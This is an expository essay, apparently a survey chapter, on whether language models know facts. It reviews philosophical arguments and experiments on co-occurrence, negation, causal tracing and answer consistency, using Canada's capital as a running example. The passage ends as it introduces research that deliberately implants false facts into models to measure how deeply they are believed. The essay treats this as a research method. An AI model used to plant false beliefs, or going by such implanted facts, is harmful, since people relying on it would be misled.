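Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied directly to Yildirim and Paul in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024). They compare a language model to a map, which does not know the way home, and to an abacus, which is not clever at arithmetic. In their view, the knowledge needed to make and use such tools belongs to the people who make and use them.

Goddu and colleagues also object to the term "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists usually apply to what people and animals learn by noticing how their own actions change what happens. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food has this kind of knowledge. They argue that prediction, however good, cannot provide it. In their example, someone repeatedly sees coloured lights on a wall in the order green, yellow, red. She can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would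 change it.

The example shows that prediction differs from causal understanding, and Yildirim and Paul admit that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that models acquire causal knowledge of the world. The example less clearly counts against knowledge of simple facts. The woman watching the wall does know that green comes after red. Similarly, people can know that Ottawa is the capital of Canada without knowing how it became the capital.

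The comparison with tools also has a gap, since serving someone else's purposes doesn't rule out knowledge. People train guide dogs to serve human purposes, but a guide dog can still know the way home. Goddu and colleagues could reply that a dog has its own needs and goals, whereas a model "does" nothing and performs only its users' tasks. Their argument would then depend on the premise that only agents can know things. They assert this premise more than they defend it in their two-page letter, and someone who thinks reliable answering is enough for knowledge would reject it.

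### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, offer an argument about what a system can learn from text. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Their argument is roughly this:

- Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
- The training data of a language model consist only of form.
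- No system can learn the relation from form alone.
- A language model therefore does not learn meaning.

They describe meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, what a speaker wants to achieve by using it. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A second set pairs each expression with its standing meaning, which people can test for truth and which stays the same whoever uses the expression. Someone might say "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" to correct a friend or to help with a crossword. The standing meaning is the same in both cases, and it is true because of how Canada is governed.

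To reach a conclusion about knowledge, one must also assume that nobody knows the fact a sentence expresses without understanding the sentence. Bender and Koller do not argue for this premise, but it fits their complaint about Petroni and colleagues, who wrote of models' "ability to recall factual knowledge". Bender and Koller call such phrases gross overclaims if they refer to anything like human recall.

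To support the third premise, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot build one because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends the kind of praise B often sent. A may accept this reply, but only because she supplies its meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to say.

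When Bender and Koller described the bear to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They expected any system trained only on form to eventually fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They argued that the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people constantly think of new things to say. Later models have weakened this part of the argument. Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, and a system that can write new sentences doesn't have to memorize every reply. Failure in conversation is therefore no longer available as evidence that models lack meaning, although good conversation doesn't prove that a model grasps meaning, since a human reader may still be supplying it.

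The second premise no longer describes most chat assistants. After learning to predict text, they are trained further on example answers and human ratings, and many also learn from images. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only to predict strings, and they accepted that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs or from signs of whether a conversation had succeeded. Human ratings are arguably such signs, but they connect the model to the world only weakly, because a rater's approval of the answer "Ottawa" gives the model little information about Ottawa that was not already in its training text.

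Capitals also differ from coconuts in how children learn about them. A parent can hand a child a coconut while saying the word, but nobody can point at Ottawa's being the capital, so children learn what a capital is mainly from explanations in words. Bender and Koller could answer that those explanations use other words, such as "city" and "people", that children have already connected to things they have seen. They cite the philosopher Stevan Harnad's example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. On this reply, a speaker needs some words linked directly to the world, and "capital" can get its meaning through them. A language model would have no such words unless its training provided that link.

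### Linking words to a scene

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) tests whether a network can learn such links merely by predicting the next token, if the training data contain them. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what is happening, such as that a child takes a book from her mother. They gave each word one token for the notes and a different token for speech, so the network had no built-in sign that "book" in a note and "book" in speech were related.

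In a typical test, a note says that the child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The network has to predict the spoken word "book". The researchers compared its prediction with what it predicts when the note mentions a toy instead. They measured each prediction by its surprisal, which is the same quantity as the training loss (−log p), and calculated

grounding gain = average surprisal with the wrong object − surprisal with the right object

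If the spoken word "book" has a probability of 0.20 after a note about a book and 0.05 after a note about a toy (invented figures), the gain for that pair is the natural log of 4, or about 1.39. Wu and colleagues averaged the gain over 100 common nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as wrong objects.

Co-occurrence might explain such gains, because a child is more likely to mention a book when one is in the scene. To check this, the researchers counted how many 512-token stretches of the training data contained both tokens for a word, then measured how much of the variation in gain between words these counts explained. In transformers, the share explained rose steeply early in training and then fell, while the gain kept growing. In LSTMs, an older type of network, the share kept rising but there was little gain.

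Wu and colleagues also found attention heads that carried information from the word in the note to the position where the network predicts the spoken word. At the end of training, switching these heads off raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, roughly halving the probability of the right word. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76.

This is good evidence that a network trained only on prediction can learn more than how often words appear together. But the researchers tested only one measure of co-occurrence, over fairly long stretches of text, so a finer statistical explanation is still possible. A network might do better than that measure by tracking which words appear in the same short scene.

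The experiment is also a weaker reply to Bender and Koller than the paper's title suggests. The notes about the scene are text, so the network linked one set of symbols to another, as the octopus could have done. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this version can be seen as a study of how models bind symbols.

They repeated the test with photographs and conversations about them, using an image-processing network that had never learned from text. For the comparison, they used software to replace the object in each photograph. The results followed the same pattern, though the effect was slightly weaker. The network did connect words to something other than words, but Bender and Koller had already accepted that paired images and text might make this possible. The result is stronger evidence against the view that a system trained to predict tokens can never connect words to things, whatever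 its data contain.

### Where the word "know" belongs

Shanahan considers when it is appropriate to say "know" or "believe". He imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then asking BOT, a simple program built on a language model, the same question. Both answer "Burundi". Bob realizes that a person has asked him something, and he wants her to learn the answer. If she doubts him, he can look at a map, ask someone else or think again. BOT can do none of this. It continues a text in which an answer is likely to follow a question.

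According to Shanahan, BOT lacks the ability to update its beliefs in light of evidence from the world. One objection is that a prisoner without books or visitors cannot check the capital of Canada either, but still knows it. Shanahan answers that this ability is a condition for having any beliefs about the world at all, not a test that each belief must pass separately. The prisoner meets the condition because she has spent her life finding things out and changing her mind.

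Shanahan also argues that a model treats facts about the world and facts about fiction alike. It predicts likely words whether the sentence is about Neil Armstrong's walk on the Moon or Frodo's return to the Shire. He concludes that the model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true.

He goes too far here. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", the inference that because developers train a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The training objective does not fully describe the mechanisms that training produces. For instance, we need experiments to find out whether the attention heads that Wang and Veitch first selected respond to truth or only to what people usually write, because we cannot infer this from the training objective.

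In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan withdraws the stronger reading of his claims, writing that he never meant to say that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He meant, in the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, that words such as "belief" are naturally used to make sense of living creatures that find things out. In his example, a person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look inside and report back, which a simple chatbot cannot do.

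The argument therefore allows for degrees. Shanahan accepts talk of "encoded" knowledge in a bare language model but considers talk of its beliefs misleading, because the model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Less caution is needed as developers add images, web searches and the ability to run programs, and less still if the system controls a robot. An assistant that looks up Canada's capital on a government website and corrects its answer is, as a whole, closer to Bob than BOT is, but the association stored in the model's weights might be unchanged.

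### Evidence that each view sets aside

If reliable answering is enough for knowledge, only the rate of correct answers in the relevant contexts would count, so the effect of distracting text would matter a great deal. It would not matter how many neurons the answer "Ottawa" depends on, or whether two wordings of the question use different ones. Niu and colleagues' finding that an edited model still links Rome with Italy would also be irrelevant, since it concerns a different question.

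Additional correct answers to cloze prompts would not change Bender and Koller's verdict, and they say that the amount of text makes no difference. They even suggest that if a system trained on text alone learned to translate accurately, this might show only that accurate translation does not require understanding. Evidence about the training data could change their verdict, such as evidence that it connects words to something outside language. Such evidence would not persuade Goddu and colleagues, who hold that a better model would still be a tool. They would need evidence that the system acts for itself.

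Shanahan would give little weight to a program's perfect score on factual questions if the program could not check any of the facts. But he does not think that a model's lack of access to the world shows that it cannot reason, because logic works the same way whatever the subject. To trust a model's reasoning fully, he says, researchers would have to look inside the model and find a mechanism that follows the logical steps.

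## Whether the model encodes a relation or only which words go together

A model can complete the usual cloze prompt whether it encodes the relation between Canada and its capital or has learned only which words go together. Researchers therefore look for tests that a model would answer differently in each case.

### When a more frequent word wins

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example. "Canada" appears with "Toronto" 246 times in the training text and with "Ottawa" only 19 times, and the model answers "Toronto" when asked for Canada's capital. They found real errors of this kind in GPT-J, which completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with "Google" instead of "Nokia". In its training text, 5,167 documents mentioned both Bell Labs and Google, and 1,744 mentioned both Bell Labs and Nokia.

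They could count these documents because GPT-J was trained on a public collection of text. They also tried a simple rule in place of a language model. For each question, the rule takes the correct answers to all questions about the same relation and picks the one that shares the most documents with the subject. It got about 60% of the facts right, roughly as many as GPT-J did when limited to the same list. However, the list already excludes many of the wrong answers that one would otherwise need to know the relation to rule out. For example, a list of capitals leaves out most of the other cities that often appear with a country's name.

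In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the correct answer did. Co-occurrence frequency alone therefore cannot explain most of its errors. The figure rose to 95% when the correct answer hardly ever appeared with the subject, but in those cases almost any familiar wrong answer would appear with the subject in more documents.

Accuracy also rose with co-occurrence, including for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both views predict this result. A document that mentions Canada and Ottawa often states that one is the capital of the other, so the co-occurrence count also measures how often the fact appeared in the training data.

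Newer models show the same dependence on frequency. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recall scholarly references and found that recall rises predictably with a model's size and with how much its training text covers the topic. The gains from size were mainly on rarer topics. *LMEnt* (2025) comes closer to separating facts from words. Its model, with about a billion parameters, was more accurate when the training text had named both the subject and the answer than when it had referred to them in other ways. A sentence about "the country's capital" can state the same fact as one that names Canada, so the names themselves seem to matter. A sentence may also be harder to learn from if the model must first work out what it refers to.

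### Negated and misprimed prompts

If a model encodes the relation, adding "not" to the prompt should change its answer. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested this by inserting negations into Petroni and colleagues' cloze prompts. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". For relations with one object per subject, such as "capital of", it gave the same top answer to the original and the negated prompt in 22.7% of cases. For the two other groups of Wikidata relations, it did so in 45.0% and 54.2% of cases.

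They also put a misleading word before the prompt, as in "Talk? Birds can", which BERT-large completed with "talk". They used only facts that the model had previously got right. Random words lowered its accuracy on one-to-one relations by 12.7 percentage points, and wrong answers to which it already assigned a fairly high probability lowered it by 30.1 points. For relations where many subjects share an object, such wrong answers lowered accuracy by 59.9 points.

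Kassner and Schütze suggested that BERT might not have learned knowledge and might mainly match prompts to similar sentences. The effect of misleading words on BERT is weak evidence for this, because the words may only have distracted the model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that such influences persist across 31 newer models. When a prompt contradicts a memorized fact, for instance by giving London as the capital of Poland, the wording of the question and even unrelated prose can affect which answer the model gives. Models rely more on the memorized answer when their training text mentions the country often.

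Negation also remains difficult. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes research from 2023 in which larger models were no better than smaller ones at noticing negation, and sometimes worse, unless they had been further trained to follow instructions.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, including Llama 3.1, on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The test compared the probabilities of two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored 92–97% without the negation and 45–58% with it. Adding the negation moved the margin between the two answers in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough to change which was more probable. In Llama 3.1, preventing later attention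 layers from using most of the prompt raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that shortcuts in these layers override an earlier, correct response to the negation.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues reported similar failures in current commercial models (*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, October 2026). They took questions a model had answered correctly and asked them again with a negation, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. These are averages over six sets of questions, including some about images and some that test logic. Models were more likely to repeat an answer if they had been more confident in it, although better knowledge of Spain's capital should make it easier to rule out Madrid.

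The question is odd, and a person might take "not" for a typing error. But the models usually gave the kind of answer it called for. When GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer, the new one belonged to the same category, such as another city, about 95% of the time. Yoon and colleagues also traced the effect of "not" inside an open model, Gemma 3. The effect mostly reached the end of the prompt through words such as "the capital of", and the model paid less attention to "Spain" only later. The network therefore processes the subject and the relation words partly separately, which a single link between "Spain" and "Madrid" would not explain. Recognizing that the answer should be a city is still much less than encoding the capital relation, because many cities, such as Toronto, are not national capitals.

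### Facts about invented countries

Models have often read about real capitals, so it is hard to know what they learned from which text. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. Their data cover 20 countries, their capitals, and 20 animals the capitals are famous for. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion.

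They wrote two sets of training texts. The "narrative" text states each fact directly in ten different ways, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" and "Copperton serves as the capital of Andoria". The "referencing" text never states a fact directly. One of its three templates assigns temporary colours to four cities and then uses a colour to identify the capital:

- Northbridge is colored in red.
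- Salton is colored in blue.
- Copperton is colored in green.
- Greystone is colored in yellow.
- The capital city of Andoria is colored in green.

The other two templates are multiple-choice questions whose answer is the letter of the correct city. The colours, letters and other cities vary at random, so they carry no lasting information about Copperton. The researchers then further trained LLaMA 3 8B, LLaMA 3 70B and Gemma 7B on one of the two sets.

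To find out what the models had learned, they computed two ratios:

comparison ratio = p(right city, after "The capital city of Andoria is") ÷ p(another city, after the same words)

negation ratio = p(right city, after "The capital city of Andoria is") ÷ p(right city, after "The capital city of Andoria is not")

The logarithm of the comparison ratio is the margin between the right city and a rival. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model with only co-occurrence statistics should have a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio near 1, since "not" does not change which names appear in the prompt. A model that encodes the relation should have high values for both ratios. The table shows the calculation with invented figures.

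| | Model with co-occurrence only | Model that encodes the relation |
|---|---|---|
| p(Copperton) after "is" | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| p(Northbridge) after "is" | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| p(Copperton) after "is not" | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Comparison ratio (natural log) | 900 (6.80) | 10 (2.30) |
| Negation ratio (natural log) | 1 (0) | 20 (3.00) |

The actual results followed this pattern. For LLaMA 3 8B trained on narrative text, Zhang and colleagues report a log comparison ratio of 13.6 and a log negation ratio of 0.003. If these are natural logarithms, the right city was about 800,000 times as likely as another city, but adding "not" hardly changed its probability. After training on the referencing text, both log ratios were between 2 and 3.5, so the association was far weaker by the comparison ratio, the usual measure, but it did respond to negation.

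The researchers also asked the models five kinds of questions. The table shows LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy in percent. The chance levels follow from the number of possible answers, assuming that a guesser knows the 20 names to choose from. They are not from the paper.

| Task | Example | Narrative | Referencing | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 | 5 |
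| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 58.2 | 98.8 | 25 |
| Reverse question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 | 5 |
| Indirect reasoning | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 | 50 |
| Two-hop question | Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 | 5 |

The two versions of the model did equally well on simple questions, which are closest to the cloze test. They differed only when a question required more than recalling the answer. The larger LLaMA model showed the same pattern.

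### Where the two kinds of learning take place

Zhang and colleagues next tried to find where the models had stored the new information. They reset the weights of one layer after another to the values they had before the extra training, once starting from the first layer and once from the last. If accuracy on a task dropped as they reset certain layers, that task depended on what those layers had learned.

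After narrative training, answers to simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while after referencing training they depended on the lowest third. Answers to multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third after either kind of training. The researchers concluded that models store co-occurrence statistics in the middle layers and factual associations in the lower ones.

They used this result to improve learning from narrative text. After training a model normally, they reset the upper two-thirds of its layers and trained it again on the same text. LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% on multiple-choice questions and from 38.8% to 51.2% on two-hop questions. Training only the lower layers from the start did not produce this improvement, perhaps because those layers then learned the co-occurrence statistics themselves.

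The ablation is more direct than causal tracing in one respect, because it removes exactly what the extra training added. But it only shows that a task needs the changes in certain layers. The lower layers may matter for multiple-choice questions because later layers can only work with information that is already available. The middle layers could then contain the same kind of link between Andoria and Copperton, but too late in the network for a second step to use it. On this explanation, the two kinds of training differ in when the model retrieves a fact, and not necessarily in whether it encodes a relation.

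### Other explanations for the difference

The experiment is good evidence that a strong association can be of little use outside simple questions, but weaker evidence that the association contains no relation at all. Even the narrative-trained model answered 38.8% of two-hop questions correctly, far more than chance. No narrative sentence mentions both Andoria and lions, so the model must have combined two things it had learned. Zhang and colleagues accept that narrative training weakly teaches factual associations.

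"Co-occurrence" is also a slightly too broad term for what the narrative-trained model learned, which seems to be only which name follows certain words. Co-occurrence doesn't depend on word order, so a model with pure co-occurrence statistics should answer reversed questions as easily as simple ones, but this model's accuracy fell by almost half when the questions were reversed.

The referencing text did not remove co-occurrence either. Each passage mentions Andoria with Copperton and three other cities, so counting words can identify the capital only across many passages. Every passage about Andoria's capital mentions Copperton, but if the three other cities are chosen at random from the remaining 19, each appears in only about 16% of these passages. The referencing text did remove the chance to learn the fact by predicting "Copperton" directly after "The capital city of Andoria is".

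Another difference is that the referencing text may also have trained the model to reason. To predict that the capital is "colored in green", the model has to make a small two-step inference, from Andoria to Copperton and then from Copperton to green. The multiple-choice templates require a similar step from the city to its letter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that training on these templates makes the multiple-choice score "meaningless", so the 98.8% in the table should be disregarded.

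Resetting layers and retraining improved two-hop answers without any referencing text, so practice in reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. But accuracy reached only 51.2%, far below the 92.5% achieved with referencing text. A better control would train a model on narrative text about Andoria and referencing text about unrelated countries. If the model could then reason about Andoria, the referencing text would have taught it a skill, and the narrative text would have been enough to teach it the fact.

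Variety in the training text may matter too. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models could recall a fact after further training only if their earlier training had included it in several wordings. The narrative text had ten templates and the referencing passages had three, but the referencing passages were less repetitive because they contained random cities, colours and letters.

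Another limitation is the small number of facts, which allows only 20 two-hop questions. The researchers also used models that had already learned English and much else from ordinary text. Repeating a few sentences many times could push the probability of "Copperton" close to 1 after any similar prompt, with or without "not". Zhang and colleagues studied only this kind of additional training, called fine-tuning. They suggest that models may learn common facts well in their original training because the training text states them in so many ways. The fact about Ottawa is common in this sense.

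The researchers also tested LLaMA 3 8B on real facts that had recently been added to Wikipedia. Its accuracy on questions combining several facts was 27.4% before training, 61.3% after training on plain statements and 74.6% after training on referencing text. Referencing text still gave better results, but by 13 percentage points, compared with 54 for the two-hop questions about invented countries. Plain statements were more useful when the model already had some information about the people and places involved.

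### What people write after "is not"

The negation ratio also has a problem, because a word's probability after "is not" depends on what people usually write there as well as on what is true. Kassner and Schütze found that BERT's top completions for "The capital of X is not" were words such as "listed", "known" and "mentioned". These are sensible continuations, but they lower the probability of every city.

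Suppose that adding "not" reduces the probability of "Ottawa" from 0.60 to 0.06 and that of "Toronto" from 0.15 to 0.015. The negation ratio for Ottawa is 10, which suggests that the model encodes the relation. But "Ottawa" is still four times as likely as "Toronto" after "The capital of Canada is not", so the model has not treated Ottawa as the city to exclude. It would be better to measure

change in margin = margin after "is" − margin after "is not"

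In this example the margin is 1.39 both times, so the change is zero. Zhou and colleagues used a similar comparison to check whether negation moved the margin in the right direction.

Even this measure can mislead for real cities. People sometimes write that the capital of Canada is not Toronto because others assume it is. A model could learn "Toronto" as a common continuation of "is not" and pass the test on word patterns alone. Zhang and colleagues' invented countries rule this out, since nobody has written about mistakes people make about Andoria. The near-zero result after narrative training is therefore informative, because the model did not distinguish the two prompts. The higher ratio after referencing training is harder to interpret without knowing what happened to the other cities.

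### Tracing an answer through the network

Another way to look for the relation is to trace how a model arrives at an answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last token to other parts of the prompt in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. Their results suggest that the models reach an answer in three steps.

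The first is subject enrichment, in which the vector at the subject's last token accumulates information about the subject in the early layers. The researchers converted this vector into scores for words and found that nearly half of the top 50 words in the upper layers also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", these words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Switching off early MLP layers at this position reduced the share of such words by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention.

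The second step is relation propagation, in which information from the rest of the prompt, such as "is owned by", reaches the last token. Blocking this information lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. The third step is attribute extraction, in which attention in later layers moves the required attribute from the subject's vector to the last token. Blocking attention to the subject in those layers lowered the probability by up to 60%.

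For "The capital of Canada is", this would mean that the model first gathers many things about Canada, then receives the information that the prompt asks for a capital, and finally extracts "Ottawa". The extraction does more than copy the word most closely linked to the subject, since the answers that attention extracted ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words that the subject's vector favoured.

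This is better evidence for the relation than a correct answer, because it shows that the relation words help select an attribute. But Geva and colleagues counted a word as an attribute if it appeared in text about the subject, which is a measure of co-occurrence. The enriched vector may therefore contain "Ottawa" without any sign that it is the capital. The relation words could also contribute separately from the subject. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier research in which "Colosseum" and "country" each independently make "Italy" more likely. Similarly, "Canada" could favour Canadian words and "capital" could favour the names of capitals, so that the model answers "Ottawa" because it fits both.

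A model that encodes only which words go together would get almost every capital right without storing any single fact such as "Paris is the capital of France." It would have trouble with relations in which direction matters. "Canada is north of the United States" and "The United States is north of Canada" contain the same words, so adding up what the words suggest gives the same result for the true sentence and the false one.

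The three steps may also happen in different parts of different models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers are important for recall in GPT-type models but found that Qwen models rely more on attention.

### Recall, heuristics and guesses

Geva and colleagues selected prompts that the model answered correctly, so their sample could include lucky guesses. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that a model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" only because the name sounds Swedish. Of the 1,209 facts that earlier research had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, they found 510 for which the model could probably have relied on such a shortcut, and 365 about subjects too obscure for it to have memorized the fact.

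They sorted completions into four groups:

- In generic language modelling, the prompt does not call for a fact, as in the middle of a story.
- In guesswork, the answer is of the right type but does not survive rewording. The researchers required a confident answer to be among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases.
- In heuristics recall, the answer is stable but depends on a surface cue, such as a person's name or a word in the prompt. They produced these cases with invented people, about whom the model could not have memorized anything.
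- In exact fact recall, the answer is correct and stable, no known cue explains it, and the subject is well known enough for the model to have memorized the fact.

Causal tracing gave different results for each group in GPT-2 XL. Only exact recall showed the clear peak that Meng and colleagues had found in the middle MLP layers at the subject. When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesses in equal parts, the average still showed the peak, although two-thirds of the cases did not show it individually. An average over correct answers can therefore make a model seem to recall facts when it is often using heuristics or guessing.

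Their results partly support the three steps. In exact recall, blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 80%, more than Geva and colleagues had found. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 15–45%, compared with about 50% when the model was guessing. The relation words therefore mattered less when the model recalled a fact than when it guessed.

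This result is some evidence against the view that recall uses the relation. If recall depends mostly on the subject, the model may only have a very strong link from the subject to one word. But the prompts all put the subject first, and the last token, such as "in" after "was born", may already carry some information about the relation. Blocking a few layers does not remove information that reached that token earlier.

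Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that the filters they use for sorting miss some shortcuts and that their results depend on the probability the model assigns to its answers. Names may also matter less in other settings. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent bias from real names when prompts identified the subject only through context, although identifying the subject this way generally made recall worse.

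Completing "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa" would probably count as exact recall, since Canada is well known and its name gives no clue to the answer. That would rule out a lucky guess, but it would not show that the model encodes the capital relation. A link between the words "Canada", "capital" and "Ottawa" could also produce the right answer when the prompt is paraphrased.

### What would settle the question

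A decisive experiment would have to use training text that states the facts plainly but doesn't reveal them through word counts. For each invented country, the text could name two cities, the capital and the largest city, and mention both equally often with the country and with the words "capital" and "largest". "Copperton is the capital of Andoria and Northbridge is its largest city" contains the same words as the sentence with the cities swapped. Each city should also come first equally often, so that the order of the cities gives no clue. A model could then identify the capital only by learning how the sentence connects the names.

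The researchers would need to mix such text with ordinary text in a model's original training, because fine-tuning on a few repeated sentences may produce unusual results. They would also have to train every model on the same reasoning examples, using other facts. They could then compare the margin between the two cities after "The capital of Andoria is", "The capital of Andoria is not" and "The largest city of Andoria is".

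Correct answers would show that the model had learned more than which words go together, but an intervention inside the network could show whether it encodes the relation separately. Researchers could take the information that the network carries from the words "largest city" to the end of one prompt and insert it into a prompt about another country's capital. If the model encodes the relation separately, its answer should change from that country's capital to its largest city, even for countries the researchers did not use to find this information.

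They could try the same intervention on existing models, where it should change "Ottawa" to "Toronto" for Canada and "Canberra" to "Sydney" for Australia. Real cities are a weaker test, because a model may already connect "largest" with famous cities such as Toronto and Sydney. If the intervention worked for real countries but failed for the invented ones, they could reasonably conclude that the model had learned which words go together and not what makes a city a capital.

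## Whether the answer stays the same and fits the model's other answers

A model that encodes the relation between countries and their capitals could still answer "Ottawa" to one wording of a question and "Toronto" to the next. Someone who did this regularly would not seem to know the capital of Canada. But people misspeak, forget a name for a moment or defer to a confident friend, and one lapse doesn't show that they never knew the fact. To judge a model fairly, researchers have to find out how often its answers change and why.

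### Different wordings of one question

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether rewording a cloze prompt changes the answer. They expanded Petroni and colleagues' templates into a collection called ParaRel, with 328 wordings for 38 relations. For example, a model should name the same television network after "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". The main measure compares the answers to every pair of wordings:

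consistency = pairs of wordings with the same answer ÷ all pairs of wordings

With n wordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If a model answers "Ottawa" to four wordings and "Toronto" to a fifth, six of the ten pairs agree, so its consistency is 60% although 80% of its answers are right. A model that answered "Toronto" all five times would score 100%, because the measure doesn't depend on whether the answers are true.

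Elazar and colleagues therefore also counted correct answers. They used the 31 relations with only one right answer per subject and limited the models' answers to objects that are correct for some subject of the same relation. The table gives results in percent for BERT-large and for a baseline that always picks the relation's most common object.

| Measure | BERT-large | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
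| Two wordings get the same answer | 61.1 | 100 |
| Right answer to the original wording | 48.1 | 23.1 |
| Right answer to at least one wording | 65.7 | 23.2 |
| Right answer to every wording | 29.5 | 23.1 |

If knowledge requires only one successful wording, about two-thirds of the facts count as known to BERT-large. If it requires success with every wording, 29.5% do, which is not much more than for the baseline, which has no information about individual subjects. Even for facts that the model got right at least once, only 65.2% of pairs of wordings produced the same answer, compared with 48.1% for the other facts.

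Requiring a correct answer for every wording is harsh, since relations had up to 20 wordings and one strange wording can be enough to make the model fail. But the large difference between the two standards means that many of BERT-large's correct answers depended on the prompt's wording.

### Five kinds of answer pattern

BERT only fills in a blank, whereas newer models answer full questions and may give a different answer each time. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore collected many answers to each question and classified the pattern. They wrote 20 paraphrases of each question and sampled 100 answers in all, letting the model reason before each one. They define the model's knowledge modes as the answers that are clearly more common than the rest. The model's knowledge is consistent if there is one mode, conflicting if there are several, and absent if there are none. Consistent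 or conflicting knowledge is also classified as correct if the modes include the right answer.

The table shows invented counts for each state when the question is which of three cities is the capital of Canada.

| State | Ottawa | Toronto | Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | 90 | 7 | 3 |
| Conflicting correct | 47 | 45 | 8 |
| Absent | 35 | 33 | 32 |
| Conflicting wrong | 6 | 48 | 46 |
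| Consistent wrong | 5 | 88 | 7 |

Four statistical tests assign the state:

1. If significantly more than half of the responses are invalid, such as refusals, the knowledge is absent.
2. If the valid answers do not differ significantly from random guessing, it is also absent.
3. Otherwise, the next test removes the less common answers until two candidates remain.
4. If one candidate is significantly more common than the other, the state is consistent. If not, it is conflicting.

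In the second row, the third test removes Montreal, and the fourth shows no significant difference between 47 and 45. The model seems to have links to both Ottawa and Toronto, which is different from having no idea. Measures of overall uncertainty can miss such differences. Xiao and colleagues point out that answers split 45–45–10 have almost the same entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, as answers split 60–20–20, although only the second has a clear favourite.

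However, they count the 60–20–20 split as consistent, which is a weak standard. If a model answered "Ottawa" 60 times and the other two cities 20 times each, only 43% of pairs of answers would agree, a lower rate than BERT-large's. Combining the paraphrases also hides the cause of the variation. A model might answer "Ottawa" every time to 12 wordings and "Toronto" every time to the other eight, or it might mix the two answers in that same proportion on every wording. The totals would be the same, but the answer depends on the wording only in the first case.

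Xiao and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on two sets of medical questions and two of general knowledge. The models more often settled on one answer, right or wrong, than split between several. When they split, the right answer was usually among the ones they gave most often. Within each family, larger models more often settled on the right answer. Adding a passage with the relevant evidence made every model do so more often, although it sometimes led smaller models to guess.

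### Facts that researchers implant and then dispute

An answer that survives rewording may still collapse when someone disputes it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied this by giving models false facts. A false fact can't be knowledge, but the model did not already have it, so the researchers could compare ways of putting it there. They called the property they wanted to measure "belief depth" and divided it into three parts:

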